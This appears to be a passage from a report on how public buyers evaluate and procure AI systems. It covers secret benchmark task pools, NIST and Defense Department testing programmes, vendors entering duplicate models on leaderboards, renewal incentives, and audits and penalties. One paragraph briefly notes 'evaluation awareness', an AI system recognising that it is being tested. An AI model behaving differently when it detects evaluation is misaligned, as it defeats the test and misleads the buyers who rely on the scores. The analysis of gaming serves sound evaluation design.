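Preparing every system equally doesn't fix a test that covers the wrong work. If the tax department tested systems only on sales tax questions, tuning every system on sales tax would help it find the best sales-tax assistant. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) analyzes this problem as a game between an evaluator and a single model developer, each of whom knows about only some of the tasks that matter. Because the developer runs its own private tests, it may know about tasks the evaluator has never considered.

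If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer builds whatever model does best on that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test that omits some tasks can guarantee the best model for society, because an omitted task might matter a great deal. This is a worst-case result, so a fixed test may still work tolerably well if the models that do best on the listed tasks also do best on the others.

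Their remedy is to keep the pool of tasks secret and draw from it at random. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws one task, and every task in the pool is equally likely. The developer's best strategy is then to maximize its average score over everything it thinks the evaluator might ask, which can include tasks that are not in the pool. A vendor of tax assistants might know from other customers that people often call about tax debts after a bankruptcy. If it suspects the department will test this, it has a reason to prepare, even if the department never thought of the question.

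How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues show that the loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4*B* × *TV*

*B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any one task. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' true importance, and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. Suppose a vendor expects 50% of the questions to be about sales tax, 30% about fuel and 20% about tobacco, while the true shares of calls are 60%, 25% and 15%. Then *TV* is 0.10 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*. If *B* is 100 points, the bound is 40 points, which is a weak guarantee for a vendor that guessed fairly well. Since the loss can never exceed *B*, the bound is useless once *TV* reaches 0.25.

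The game also leaves out rivals, which matter when a single task decides a contract. A vendor that is slightly ahead on 60% of the tasks and does very badly on the rest would win 60% of the time against a rival that is good at everything. Drawing more tasks reduces this problem and makes the score less noisy. If a system's scores on a pool of 100 tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 points for a trial with one task, 6.0 for a trial with ten and 3.5 for a trial with 25.

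But every task the evaluator uses can teach developers something about the pool. Truong and colleagues consider an evaluator that draws *k* tasks in each round and reveals them afterwards. After *t* rounds the developer has seen *m* = *kt* tasks, and the loss is at most

4*B* × *m* / (*m* + |*F*|)

where |*F*| is the total number of tasks that matter. The fraction is the weight that the developer gives to what it has seen, as opposed to its original beliefs. With 100 tasks and ten revealed per round, the bound grows quickly.

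| Rounds completed | Tasks revealed | Largest loss, 100 tasks in all | Largest loss, 1,000 tasks in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.36*B* | 0.04*B* |
| 2 | 20 | 0.67*B* | 0.08*B* |
| 3 | 30 | 0.92*B* | 0.12*B* |
| 4 | 40 | 1.14*B* | 0.15*B* |
| 10 | 100 | 2.00*B* | 0.36*B* |

From the fourth round on, the bound for 100 tasks exceeds *B*, the largest possible loss, so it no longer guarantees anything. In general, this happens once the number of tasks revealed exceeds a third of the total. Developers may still be far from mastering the test at that point, because the formula gives only an upper limit. But the formula also assumes that a developer starts with exactly the right beliefs about which tasks matter, and few will.

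Adding new tasks can restore the guarantee, but only if they fill gaps in the test. If the tax department writes fresh sales-tax questions every month, vendors will still learn that fuel tax never comes up. Truong and colleagues therefore have the evaluator look for neglected tasks through user complaints, coverage reviews, and comparisons of how models rank on different parts of the test. The evaluator then shifts the test's mix toward those tasks. If the evaluator corrects 10% of the mix in each round, the part of their bound that comes from the original gap falls to about 35% of its starting value after ten rounds and 12% after 20. Some error remains because the evaluator finds gaps partly by chance.

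Keeping a test hard to prepare for takes a lot of continuing work. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. They also point out that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit. In a public purchase, a losing vendor that can't see the questions has little basis for challenging the result.

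Leaks are less of a risk for a buyer who runs a single trial, provided vendors don't get scores back while they are still tuning their systems. The risk is greater on a shared platform that reuses its tests, such as GSA's USAi, if vendors can find out what the tests contain. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, since an AI system may recognize that it is being tested without having seen any of the questions before.

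### Government tests on unpublished data

In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data their developers cannot see (NIST, 2026). Outside organizations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. In the first three tasks, models analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

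A buyer could supply its own data and learn how leading models perform without building a test. The program is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model, according to the road map that NIST (2026) published that month, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. It also plans a regularly updated public leaderboard, so developers could gradually learn what its tests reward even if the data never leak.

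The Defense Department wants something closer to a buyer's trial. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, working with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that connects to AI systems, runs tests on them and scores the results. It also asked for ways to build benchmarks, and listed "gaming resistance" among the requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The benchmarks must work for unclassified, secret and top-secret tasks.

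Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, adds that the benchmarks must adapt as requirements and models change, the kind of upkeep Truong and colleagues recommend. But the government intends to use the harness across many programs. Each use may reveal a little more of the test, so the benchmarks will need to be renewed more often than a test for a single purchase.

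### Several entries from one vendor

A secret test still has some luck in it, and a vendor can exploit the luck by entering the same system several times. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study this on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a quality *R* and assumes that model *j* beats model *k* with probability

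exp(*Rⱼ*) / [exp(*Rⱼ*) + exp(*Rₖ*)]

The top models are close together. When Hays and colleagues wrote their paper, the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, so a few lucky votes could move a model several places.

Entering an extra copy of a model gives the developer another chance of a lucky score, but it also adds a competitor, which slightly changes every other model's score. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, the extra chance outweighs the change in scores, as long as the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. If five vendors have equally good systems and one enters five copies, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 56%. In simulations based on Arena's published scores from January 2026, a single extra copy raised some models by seven places or more.

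Under their solution, each developer ranks its own models. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the platform lowers the higher score to match. Suppose a vendor enters two identical copies and ranks copy A first. If A scores 82 and B scores 85, the platform lowers B to 82. If A scores 85 and B scores 82, both scores stand. Either way, the vendor's best score is A's, so entering B doesn't give it a second chance at a lucky score. The vendor in the earlier example that reported the best of 20 equal versions would gain nothing, because it would have to name its best version before seeing the scores.

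The platform doesn't need to know which entries are copies, which helps because it may not have access to the models' weights, and a developer could disguise a copy with small changes. If developers rank their models correctly, the adjustment can't increase the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, it also made the overall ranking more accurate when developers made some ranking mistakes, though not when their rankings were very poor.

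Developers can still get around the rule if they can enter models one at a time. A developer could enter a copy, look at its score and, if it was disappointing, list a new copy above it, repeating this until a copy scored well by luck. A buyer can prevent this by setting one deadline for all entries. Developers may also misreport their rankings when they compete in several categories. A developer with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one might list the open one first, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't reduce the open model's chance of winning its category. Hays and colleagues show that adjusting scores separately within each category removes this incentive.

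When a trial ends in one contract, the buyer can get almost the same effect more simply by asking each vendor to name one entry before scoring starts, since a vendor's best score is always that of the entry it listed first. But a vendor with two very different systems then has to guess which one the buyer needs. The buyer could let it try both on practice questions and then score its choice on fresh ones, which is how Hays and colleagues suggest private testing should work on a leaderboard.

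Neither rule covers copies that arrive through different companies. If three vendors enter assistants built on the same model with similar instructions, the company behind that model has three chances to win, even though each vendor has followed the rules. The buyer can at least ask every vendor which model it uses.

### When scores set prices

Hiding tasks and preparing every system equally are both meant to make a score depend less on gaming. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) find that when scores determine prices, a partial improvement of this kind increases gaming if the score mostly reflects gaming to begin with. When scores instead determine who gets a fixed number of places, an improvement always reduces average gaming.

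Improving a test may give vendors a stronger reason to game it, because buyers trust a better test more. A buyer that knows a test is unreliable will pay little for each extra point. If the test improves, the buyer will pay more per point, and this may more than make up for gaming adding fewer points.

A simple model with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose true quality and skill at gaming each vary across vendors with a standard deviation of 1, and one unit of gaming adds *a* points to the score. A buyer that pays for expected quality will pay 1/(1 + *a*²) for each point, so a unit of gaming earns *a*/(1 + *a*²). In a contest for a fixed prize, an extra point is worth more when scores are closer together. Its value is proportional to 1/√(1 + *a*²), so a unit of gaming earns an amount proportional to *a*/√(1 + *a*²).

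| Points added by a unit of gaming | Price the buyer pays per point | Return on gaming when scores set prices | Return on gaming when ranks set places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The last two columns use different scales, so only the changes within each column are meaningful. When scores set prices, cutting the effect of gaming from 3 points to 1 raises the return on gaming from 0.30 to 0.50. The return falls only after differences in quality begin to outweigh differences in gaming. When ranks set places, the return falls with every cut.

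A trial for one contract at a fixed price belongs to the second case, so the buyer can improve the test without worrying that this will encourage gaming. Making the trial more precise, by contrast, increased both gaming and useful effort in the earlier example. A longer test reduces the effect of luck but leaves each question just as easy to game.

In many AI purchases, however, the score also affects the price. This happens when the buyer negotiates the price after seeing the results or pays a bonus for accuracy, or when a vendor can use its result in a government trial to charge other customers more. Bhattacharya's findings on the Navy's contracts already gave a reason to agree on the price before the trial, and Gans and Kominers give another. They also find that gaming sometimes helps to sort good performers from bad ones, depending on how the prizes are spread, so a rule that reduces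 gaming won't always lead to a better choice.

### How much each question should count

Most benchmarks report a plain average, in which every question counts equally. Haupt and colleagues ask what the weights should be when developers respond to them. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, so the designer announces the weights and a developer then decides where to put its effort. For a test with a single question, the best weight is

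*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*)

where *w* is the value of doing better on that question, *x* is how easily effort improves the result, *s* is the variance due to luck, and *r* is the developer's dislike of risk. With several questions the formula uses matrices, because the same work can improve many answers at once:

***v*** = (*M* + *rΣ*)⁻¹ *M**w***

Here *M* records how easily effort improves the questions, separately and together, and *Σ* records their noise.

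Suppose two unrelated questions are equally valuable, with *w* and *r* both equal to 1. One is easy to improve and fairly precise, with *x* = 4 and *s* = 1, and gets a weight of 0.8. The other is hard to improve and noisy, with *x* = 1 and *s* = 4, and gets a weight of 0.2. A heavy weight on the noisy question would expose the developer to a lot of risk and produce little improvement.

Haupt and colleagues applied these ideas to OLMES, a standard collection of language-model tests. They used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with to value each question, and found that few questions involved the work those workers wanted improved. For a given budget, fine-tuning on examples improved performance most on about half the questions, reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a third, and more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of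 text) on only 14%. A plain average of the question scores would therefore steer developers toward fine-tuning.

A buyer should be careful about using the formula to choose a system. Its weights encourage useful investment, but a trial also has to identify the best existing system. If no vendor can do much to improve accuracy on rare tax cases before the deadline, the formula gives those cases little weight, even though they may be where the systems differ. The formula also counts a higher score on a valuable question as a real improvement. A question that vendors can easily game has a high *x*, so it would get more weight unless the buyer lowered *w* to reflect how little of the gain would carry over to actual calls.

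## The case for repeated competition after adoption

Even a trial with perfectly weighted questions shows only how a system performed before the contract began. Defenders of repeated competition therefore want less to depend on the first trial. They would choose the first winner by any reasonable test, keep the option of switching to a rival, and rely on the vendor's wish to keep the business. A vendor that won by gaming the trial would then have to win again after the buyer had seen its system at work.

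The simplest way to repeat the competition is to sign a short contract and then take new bids. A buyer can also keep two vendors and give more of the business to whichever performs better, or hold ordinary competitions but count each vendor's past performance in the next award. Another option is a standing challenger, a rival system that handles a small part of the work all year. For example, a tenth of the California tax department's calls in 2022–23 would have been about 66,000. If the buyer assigns those calls at random, it can compare the two systems on live work, and a decline will show up whether the vendor or the AI system itself caused it.

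### Future profit as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assumed that customers discover poor quality only after buying, and that every customer then leaves for good. Even the threat of losing every customer doesn't always make the seller keep its promise. If competition has pushed the price down to the seller's costs, future sales bring in no profit, so the seller loses nothing when its customers leave. It earns more by selling poor quality at the price of good quality until customers find out.

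The price therefore has to exceed the costs that the seller could recover by leaving the business. If an honest vendor earns a profit of *m* every year and the interest rate is *r*, its future profit is worth *m*/*r* today. If getting caught costs the vendor all of this, the deterrence condition becomes

*s* ≤ *p* × *m*/*r*

If cheating saves the vendor $600,000 a year, the chance of detection is 20% and the interest rate is 10%, the vendor needs a profit of at least $300,000 a year to stay honest. If detection were certain, as Klein and Leffler assume, $60,000 would be enough.

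Economists call this kind of profit a bond, because the vendor forfeits it by misbehaving. Klein and Leffler compare the higher price to "protection money". A buyer that bargains the price down to cost saves money but removes the vendor's reason to behave well. Investments that a vendor cannot resell can be part of the bond. For example, if SymSoft had paid for its own connection to California's security monitoring, it would have needed to keep the contract to earn the money back.

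The bond fails if everyone knows when the business will end. In the final year the vendor has no future sales to lose, so it delivers poor quality, and a buyer that expects this will pay only for poor quality. The previous year then becomes the last one in which the vendor has future sales to protect, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler point out that this reasoning doesn't hold if the end date is uncertain. A vendor has a reason to keep its standards up if it might win another term, but loses that reason once it knows the buyer is about to build its own system.

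### How open bidding can weaken the bond

Competition makes a vendor easier to replace, but it also makes the vendor's future business less certain. Suppose renewal is worth $4m to the incumbent, degrading the service would save it $0.6m, and the buyer has a 20% chance of noticing and refusing to renew. If an honest incumbent wins renewal 90% of the time, the expected loss from degrading the service is 20% × 90% × $4m, or $0.72m, which is more than the saving, so the vendor stays honest.

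Now suppose the buyer opens the next contract to four equally good vendors, including the incumbent. An honest incumbent wins only 25% of the time, so the expected loss falls to $0.2m, and the vendor degrades the service because it would probably lose the contract anyway.

| Renewal rule | Chance of renewal if the buyer finds no fault | Chance of renewal if the buyer catches the vendor | Expected loss from degrading | Vendor's better choice |
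|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent usually stays unless it misbehaves | 90% | 0% | $0.72m | Deliver |
| Four equal vendors bid, and the buyer excludes a vendor it has caught | 25% | 0% | $0.20m | Degrade |
| Four equal vendors bid, and the buyer ignores past conduct | 25% | 25% | $0 | Degrade |
| Buyer always renews | 100% | 100% | $0 | Degrade |

Re-competition disciplines a vendor only if good conduct improves its chance of renewal. In this example, good conduct must raise that chance by at least 75 percentage points. An open auction that ignores past conduct therefore deters degradation no better than automatic renewal does.

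The example favors open bidding because it keeps the value of renewal at $4m. *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening* (Calzolari and Spagnolo, 2009) analyzes a buyer that holds repeated auctions, can see the quality it gets but can't prove it in court, and excludes any vendor that falls short. In their model, an additional rival lowers both a vendor's chance of winning and its profit if it wins.

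Suppose vendors' yearly costs before any spending on quality are spread evenly between $2m and $3m. The cheapest vendor wins and is paid the second-lowest cost. With two vendors, the average price is $2.67m and each vendor's expected profit is $167,000 per auction. With four, the average price falls to $2.40m and each vendor's expected profit to $50,000. If vendors value next year's money at 90% of this year's, the model gives the most a vendor will spend on quality to stay eligible for future auctions.

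| Number of vendors | Length of contract | Most a vendor will spend on quality per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | $1.50m |
| 4 | 1 year | $0.45m |
| 2 | 3 years | $0.17m |
| 4 | 3 years | $0.05m |

Longer contracts weaken the bond because they delay the next auction and give the vendor more time to save money by cheating. The model overstates this effect for vendors with lasting cost advantages because it assumes that costs change every year, so a low-cost vendor profits from its advantage only in the first year. If the advantage lasted the whole term, two vendors on three-year contracts would each spend up to $0.45m.

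Calzolari and Spagnolo recommend an open auction when quality that a court can't verify matters little. As that quality becomes more important, the buyer should limit bidding to a smaller group of vendors and exclude any that fall short. When it is crucial, the buyer should use a single vendor on short contracts, renewed as long as quality holds up. A discretionary bonus could also give vendors some reason to maintain quality, but they have no reason to believe the promise if the buyer can refuse to pay and switch to a vendor outside the group. Public buyers often can't pay such bonuses.

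According to Taylor and Wiggins (1997), American carmakers customarily awarded yearly contracts to the lowest bidder, while Japanese carmakers awarded contracts for the life of a model, usually four years, and favored incumbents that had performed well. Calzolari and Spagnolo add that Toyota limited its orders to a small group of trusted suppliers, gave the best ones a larger share and replaced those that fell short. The longer Japanese contracts should have weakened discipline, but suppliers had to perform well to be favored at renewal. The two industries also differed in many other ways, so the contrast only illustrates the theory.

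### Making good conduct count

A buyer can reward past conduct without choosing a worse system. *The Allocation of Future Business* (Andrews and Barron, 2016) studies a buyer with several suppliers whose productivity changes over time and is sometimes tied. Its rule gives each job to the most productive supplier and breaks ties in favor of whichever did good work most recently. If productivity doesn't vary too widely, this rule achieves the best possible outcome whenever any rule can. It also works in some cases where a rule based only on current productivity would fail because the parties care too little about the future. Buyers of AI systems could use the same tie-break when two systems' scores fall within the trial's margin of error.

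The rule is fairly forgiving, since a favored supplier that fails keeps its place until a more productive rival wins a job and does it well. Andrews and Barron cite reports that Honda similarly kept suppliers that had performed poorly but subjected them to closer scrutiny and extra shifts. In their model, the buyer can punish a single failure with a lower payment, so a buyer that can't do this may need to be less forgiving.

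In a formal auction, a buyer can instead add a handicap to the price of a vendor that fell short. A $0.3m handicap makes a $2.2m bid compete as though it were $2.5m. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2025), in *To discriminate or not to discriminate*, compare this with an auction in which two firms face the same maximum price, and the buyer lowers it for both after a failure. If the maximum is normally high enough for either firm to cover its costs, the two methods give the buyer the same result. A maximum below that level saves money but reduces quality, and the buyer may receive no valid bid. The handicap is better when the project and its quality are valuable enough to justify the higher price. Neither method always makes it easier to sustain cooperation.

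Some companies calculate how much a supplier's poor performance costs them. In *Dynamic Business Share Allocation in a Supply Chain with Competing Suppliers*, Li, Zhang and Fine describe a scorecard that the computer maker Sun Microsystems used in the 1990s. A supplier that scored 86 out of 100 learned that every dollar Sun spent with it really cost Sun $1.14. Sun also told suppliers their rivals' highest scores.

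Splitting the work between two vendors can preserve more of the bond than auctioning the whole contract. In the renewal example, a vendor with an even chance of winning everything would save $0.6m by degrading and expect to lose only 20% × 50% × $4m, or $0.4m. If each vendor instead does half the work and can count on keeping its half, the expected loss is still $0.4m (20% × $2m), but degrading saves only $0.3m, so neither vendor gains by it. This assumes that costs and profits fall in proportion to the work, which is less likely if each vendor has large fixed costs.

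Li and colleagues examine how such shares should change over time when the buyer can't observe effort directly. Under the best contract in their model, a supplier that performs well for long enough can reach a "business-as-usual" state, in which its share is fixed and both suppliers make little effort thereafter. The prospect of reaching this state motivates suppliers earlier on. If both repeatedly perform poorly, they can end up in a permanent tournament in which both work hard. A buyer that uses shares as rewards may therefore have to accept some complacency later, even under a well-designed scheme.

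### When to favor the incumbent

Much of the theory of second sources (suppliers that can take over some or all of the incumbent's work) comes from defense purchasing and concerns costs more than hidden quality. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, consider a developer that produces the first units and then must bid against a second source for the rest. The developer's costs fall with experience, but the government doesn't know what they are. The best contracts encourage the developer to reveal its costs, and if they are high, the government stops buying the new system and switches to an even more expensive alternative.

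A buyer can save money on average by being willing to replace an incumbent with a more expensive supplier. Suppose an incumbent's cost is equally likely to be $0.8m or $1m, and only the incumbent knows which. A buyer with no alternative has to offer $1m to be sure of getting the service. If an entrant can supply it for $1.05m, the buyer can offer the incumbent $0.8m and turn to the entrant if the incumbent refuses. The buyer then pays $0.925m on average. *Managing Supplier Switching* (Demski, Sappington and Spiller, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the two suppliers' costs are related. In that model, the buyer can also learn something about the incumbent's costs from the entrant's, which helps it limit the incumbent's profit.

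These savings depend on the buyer being willing to switch, and that willingness can discourage the incumbent from investing. For example, suppose a vendor could spend $100,000 reorganizing the tax department's manuals, which would save $150,000 for whoever holds the next contract. A vendor with a 90% chance of renewal would do the work because it would expect to save $135,000, but one with a 25% chance would expect to save only $37,500 and would leave the manuals alone.

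*Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity* (Laffont and Tirole, 1987) shows how a buyer should adjust the second contest to allow for this. In its model, an incumbent invests in the first period and may face an entrant in the second. The buyer sees the incumbent's total costs but not how much it invested. If the entrant could benefit from the investment, as with the manuals, the buyer should favor the incumbent, because a better chance of staying makes the incumbent more willing to invest. The preference should be stronger for a less efficient incumbent, which is more likely to lose and so has less reason to invest.

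If the investment is useful only to the incumbent, such as tuning its own model, the buyer should favor the entrant. The incumbent already counts the risk of losing this investment when deciding how much to spend, so it needs no extra encouragement. It also starts the second contest with an advantage, which an entrant can match only by being unusually efficient. The buyer therefore knows more about that entrant's underlying costs and can leave it less profit.

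Skills gained through practice are another reason to favor the incumbent. A vendor that makes little effort in the first period, perhaps to hide how efficient it is, learns less and has higher costs in the second. Those later costs matter more to a vendor that expects to stay, so a better chance of renewal discourages holding back.

The buyer should lean toward the incumbent when an entrant can take over the incumbent's investment, even though that is also when the entrant is most likely to win and most useful to society. In the published version of the paper, Laffont and Tirole conclude that the gains from second sourcing "are not so large as one might hope". A buyer can avoid part of the problem by paying for transferable work separately and owning the result, so that reorganized manuals, for example, belong to the tax department.

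### The ratchet effect and window dressing

Repeated competition can also create a ratchet effect, in which a vendor holds back now because good results would lead the buyer to demand more later. Suppose a vendor could raise its assistant's accuracy from 97% to 99% for $20,000 a year, and the buyer offers a one-time bonus of $50,000 for the improvement. The vendor would gain $30,000 in the first year. But if the buyer then requires 99% for the next three years without a bonus, the vendor spends another $60,000 and ends up $30,000 worse off than if it had stayed at 97%.

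Defenders can reasonably reply that rivals make holding back risky. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments in which workers could restrict their output to avoid tougher terms later. They found a substantial ratchet effect without competition, but competition nearly eliminated it, whether market conditions favored firms or workers. An experiment by Depew and a coauthor found that the effect returned when workers could communicate. Two vendors that meet in every round may find it easy to coordinate, and splitting the work between them can increase that risk. According to *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, theory predicts that dual sourcing creates strong incentives to collude unless the bidders are unsure of each other's costs.

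Calzolari and Spagnolo also expect a small group of vendors on short contracts to collude more easily. But they show that a buyer can sometimes gain from this collusion, because higher prices give each vendor more profit to lose by cutting quality. This result applies when quality is very important and the buyer has few other ways to reward it, so it isn't much reassurance for a buyer that mainly wants a lower price.

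As renewal approaches, a vendor has the opposite temptation, to look better than it is. *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* (Iossa and Rey, 2009) analyzes contracts in which recent performance is a better guide to future performance than older performance is, so contractors work harder near the end. The prospect of renewal encourages productive investment early in the contract, but window dressing crowds it out toward the end. A vendor can game a renewal review, which is another competitive trial, by switching to its best model for the last few months. A late improvement gains the vendor less if the buyer compares the incumbent with a challenger throughout the year.

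Theory gives no simple answer on how long contracts should be. In the 2009 version of their paper, Iossa and Rey found that frequent renewal improves performance if investment is relatively cheap, but that otherwise longer contracts lead to more effort. In a 2013 revision, they concluded that long contracts may strengthen the effect of reputation and that short ones may be best when investment has lasting effects. Calzolari and Spagnolo's argument for short contracts depends on the buyer seeing quality clearly each time, which is harder with an AI assistant than with most car parts.

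### The cost of keeping rivals available

Every new round of bidding costs money. In the earlier example with four vendors, a longer contract would have built in an average cost of $2.50m for the coming year, while a new auction lowers the average price to $2.40m. The buyer therefore can't justify a trial that costs more than $100,000 on price alone. Changing vendors adds switching costs, and a buyer that keeps two vendors pays for integration and training twice. The buyer also needs new questions for each trial.

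Riordan and Sappington (1989) found in *Second Sourcing* that a second source is often of limited value and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single supplier would. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* is more favorable, finding that splitting the work can sometimes reduce the buyer's total expected cost when production brings learning and entry is costly. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) also gives some support to the case for a second supplier. It reports that, for five parts of the Sidewinder missile, the first supplier cut its prices further after a second one arrived, and the newcomer's prices were competitive immediately. But missile parts have fixed specifications, so these price cuts are weak evidence on whether competition protects quality that the buyer can't specify.

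Short contracts do not always discourage investment. Calzolari and Spagnolo cite a study of British railway operators by Affuso and Newbery, which found that shorter contracts encouraged discretionary investment, perhaps because operators wanted to win the next franchise. This is the opposite of the outcome in the manuals example. Both outcomes are possible because investment that improves a vendor's chance of renewal is worth making even under a short contract.

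A buyer may not need to keep a second vendor working if it has a credible alternative. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organization, notes that the armed services can respond to a high price by buying more of a similar system and less of the expensive one. Lewis and Yildirim (2005), in *Managing Switching Costs in Multiperiod Procurements with Strategic Buyers*, show that a credible threat to replace the incumbent can make suppliers price more competitively even when switching costs are high. An AI buyer could make its threat more credible by owning its test questions, logs and tuned instructions, and by requiring vendors to use a standard connection to its systems.

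Trust and competition can also coexist. Calzolari and Felli, with several coauthors, surveyed the German car industry and found that more trust between buyers and suppliers was associated with better parts and more competition among suppliers, but only for parts with simple technology. They explain this difference by the cost of switching suppliers. An AI assistant connected to many of a buyer's systems is probably more like the sophisticated parts.

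Defenders don't have to rely on future business alone. MacLeod's survey concludes that Klein and Leffler's mechanism is generally not the most efficient way to enforce an incomplete contract, and that performance pay and better legal enforcement can often improve the outcome. In the renewal example with an open auction among four vendors, the vendor's expected loss from degrading the service was $0.4m less than the amount it saved. A $2m penalty for proven degradation would close that gap if the buyer could prove every case it noticed.

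## The case for audits and penalties after adoption

When open bidding leaves a vendor with too little future business to lose, financial penalties in its contract can give it more reason to maintain the quality it showed in the trial. Defenders of audits would write that quality into the contract, check the system while people are using it, and charge the vendor if it falls short.

The contract can require the vendor to keep running the system it tried, or to keep performing as well as it did in the trial. Requiring the same system prevents a switch to a cheaper model but not preparation gaming, while a performance requirement covers both. If the assistant scored 97% in the trial but scores 90% on taxpayers' real questions, the vendor owes money for the missing 7 points, even if it has not changed the model. Vendors then have less reason to inflate a trial result, because a higher score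 raises the standard they must meet after adoption.

Performance in use also depends on things the vendor doesn't control. If the legislature rewrites the sales tax and callers start asking harder questions, accuracy may fall even though the assistant hasn't gotten worse. A vendor that has to pay for such drops will raise its price or promise less. The buyer can limit the problem by scoring the system on questions of similar difficulty each quarter, or by comparing it with a standing challenger that handles the same kinds of calls.

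### More checks or larger penalties

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offense against the punishment they expect. The authorities can deter them by catching more of them or punishing them more heavily. Catching people takes police and courts, while a fine only transfers money. In this model, it is therefore better to check rarely and impose large fines.

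The deterrence condition gives the same answer at first. The vendor in the earlier example saves $0.6m a year by serving a cheaper model.

| Policy | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Vendor's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $4m | $0.4m | Degrade |
| Double the chance of detection | 20% | $4m | $0.8m | Deliver |
| Double the penalty | 10% | $8m | $0.8m | Deliver |
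| Double the penalty, but the vendor can pay only $5m | 10% | $5m | $0.5m | Degrade |
| The same vendor, with slightly more detection | 12% | $5m | $0.6m | Deliver |

Doubling the penalty works as well as doubling the chance of detection and costs the buyer less, because an honest vendor never has to pay. The argument fails in the fourth row. Under limited liability, a company's owners don't have to cover its debts, so a vendor can lose no more than the company has. Once the penalty reaches that limit, raising it further has no effect, and the buyer has to check more. A buyer can partly get around the limit by holding money in advance. If it keeps back $0.5m of the fee until the year's checks are complete, it can collect that much even from a vendor with no money.

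Doubling the number of checks less than doubles the chance of detection, because two checks may catch the same fault. If each check has a 10% chance of finding it, two independent checks have a 19% chance. If each has a 50% chance, two have a 75% chance.

Becker also discussed the view, common among people with experience of the courts, that the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment. In his model, this would mean that offenders like taking risks. A vendor close to bankruptcy or a sales manager who receives a bonus before the audit may behave that way.

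Large penalties have another cost when checks make mistakes. If the buyer wrongly accuses an honest vendor with probability *q*, honesty no longer avoids the penalty entirely, and the deterrence condition becomes

*s* ≤ (*p* − *q*) × *L*

Suppose the buyer catches 20% of vendors that degrade the service and wrongly accuses 5% of those that don't. With a $4m penalty, the right-hand side is 15% × $4m, or $0.6m, which is just enough to deter degradation. But an honest vendor now expects to lose $0.2m a year and will add that to its bid. Doubling the penalty would double that loss. If a longer test cut false accusations to 1%, the right-hand side would rise to $0.76m and the honest vendor's expected loss would fall to $0.04m. A buyer that can afford either should usually improve the check before it raises the penalty.

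### What to check and what to announce

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied an investor who must pay for an inspection to see what a borrower's project earned. The borrower gains by reporting low earnings and keeping the difference. Among rules that set in advance which reports lead to an inspection, the best one accepts a fixed repayment without inspection and inspects whenever the borrower reports being unable to pay it. The investor therefore inspects the reports that the borrower could gain by faking. An AI vendor gains instead by reporting good results, so a buyer should check claims that the system met its target and can usually accept an admission that it didn't.

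Townsend also showed that random inspections can do better than a fixed rule. Suppose a vendor earns a $20,000 bonus for every month in which it reports accuracy above 95%. Each check costs the buyer $10,000, and a vendor caught in a false claim loses $100,000. Checking every month costs $120,000 a year. Checking one month in five at random costs about $24,000 a year, and the expected penalty of $20,000 still cancels the gain from a false claim. If the buyer instead announced checks only in March and September, the vendor could safely make false claims in the other ten months.

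Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, developed the case for random checks when the person reporting dislikes risk. They also found that the best policy rewards people whom an audit finds honest. A reward can help when limited liability caps the penalty. At a 10% chance of detection, the vendor that could pay only $5m would still degrade its system, because it would save $0.6m and expect to lose only $0.5m. If the buyer also pays $1m whenever a check finds that the vendor kept its promise, and checks never make mistakes, an honest vendor expects to gain $0.1m, the same as a dishonest one. The reward costs the buyer $0.1m a year on average.

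These policies work only if the buyer sticks to them. Once the threat of an audit has made vendors honest, audits find nothing, and a manager looking for savings will want to stop them. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and recovers $500,000 if the vendor has cheated. A buyer that decides each year whether to audit will do so only if it thinks the chance of cheating is at least 10%, so it can never bring cheating below 10%. Writing the audits into the contract and setting aside the money at the start makes them harder to cancel.

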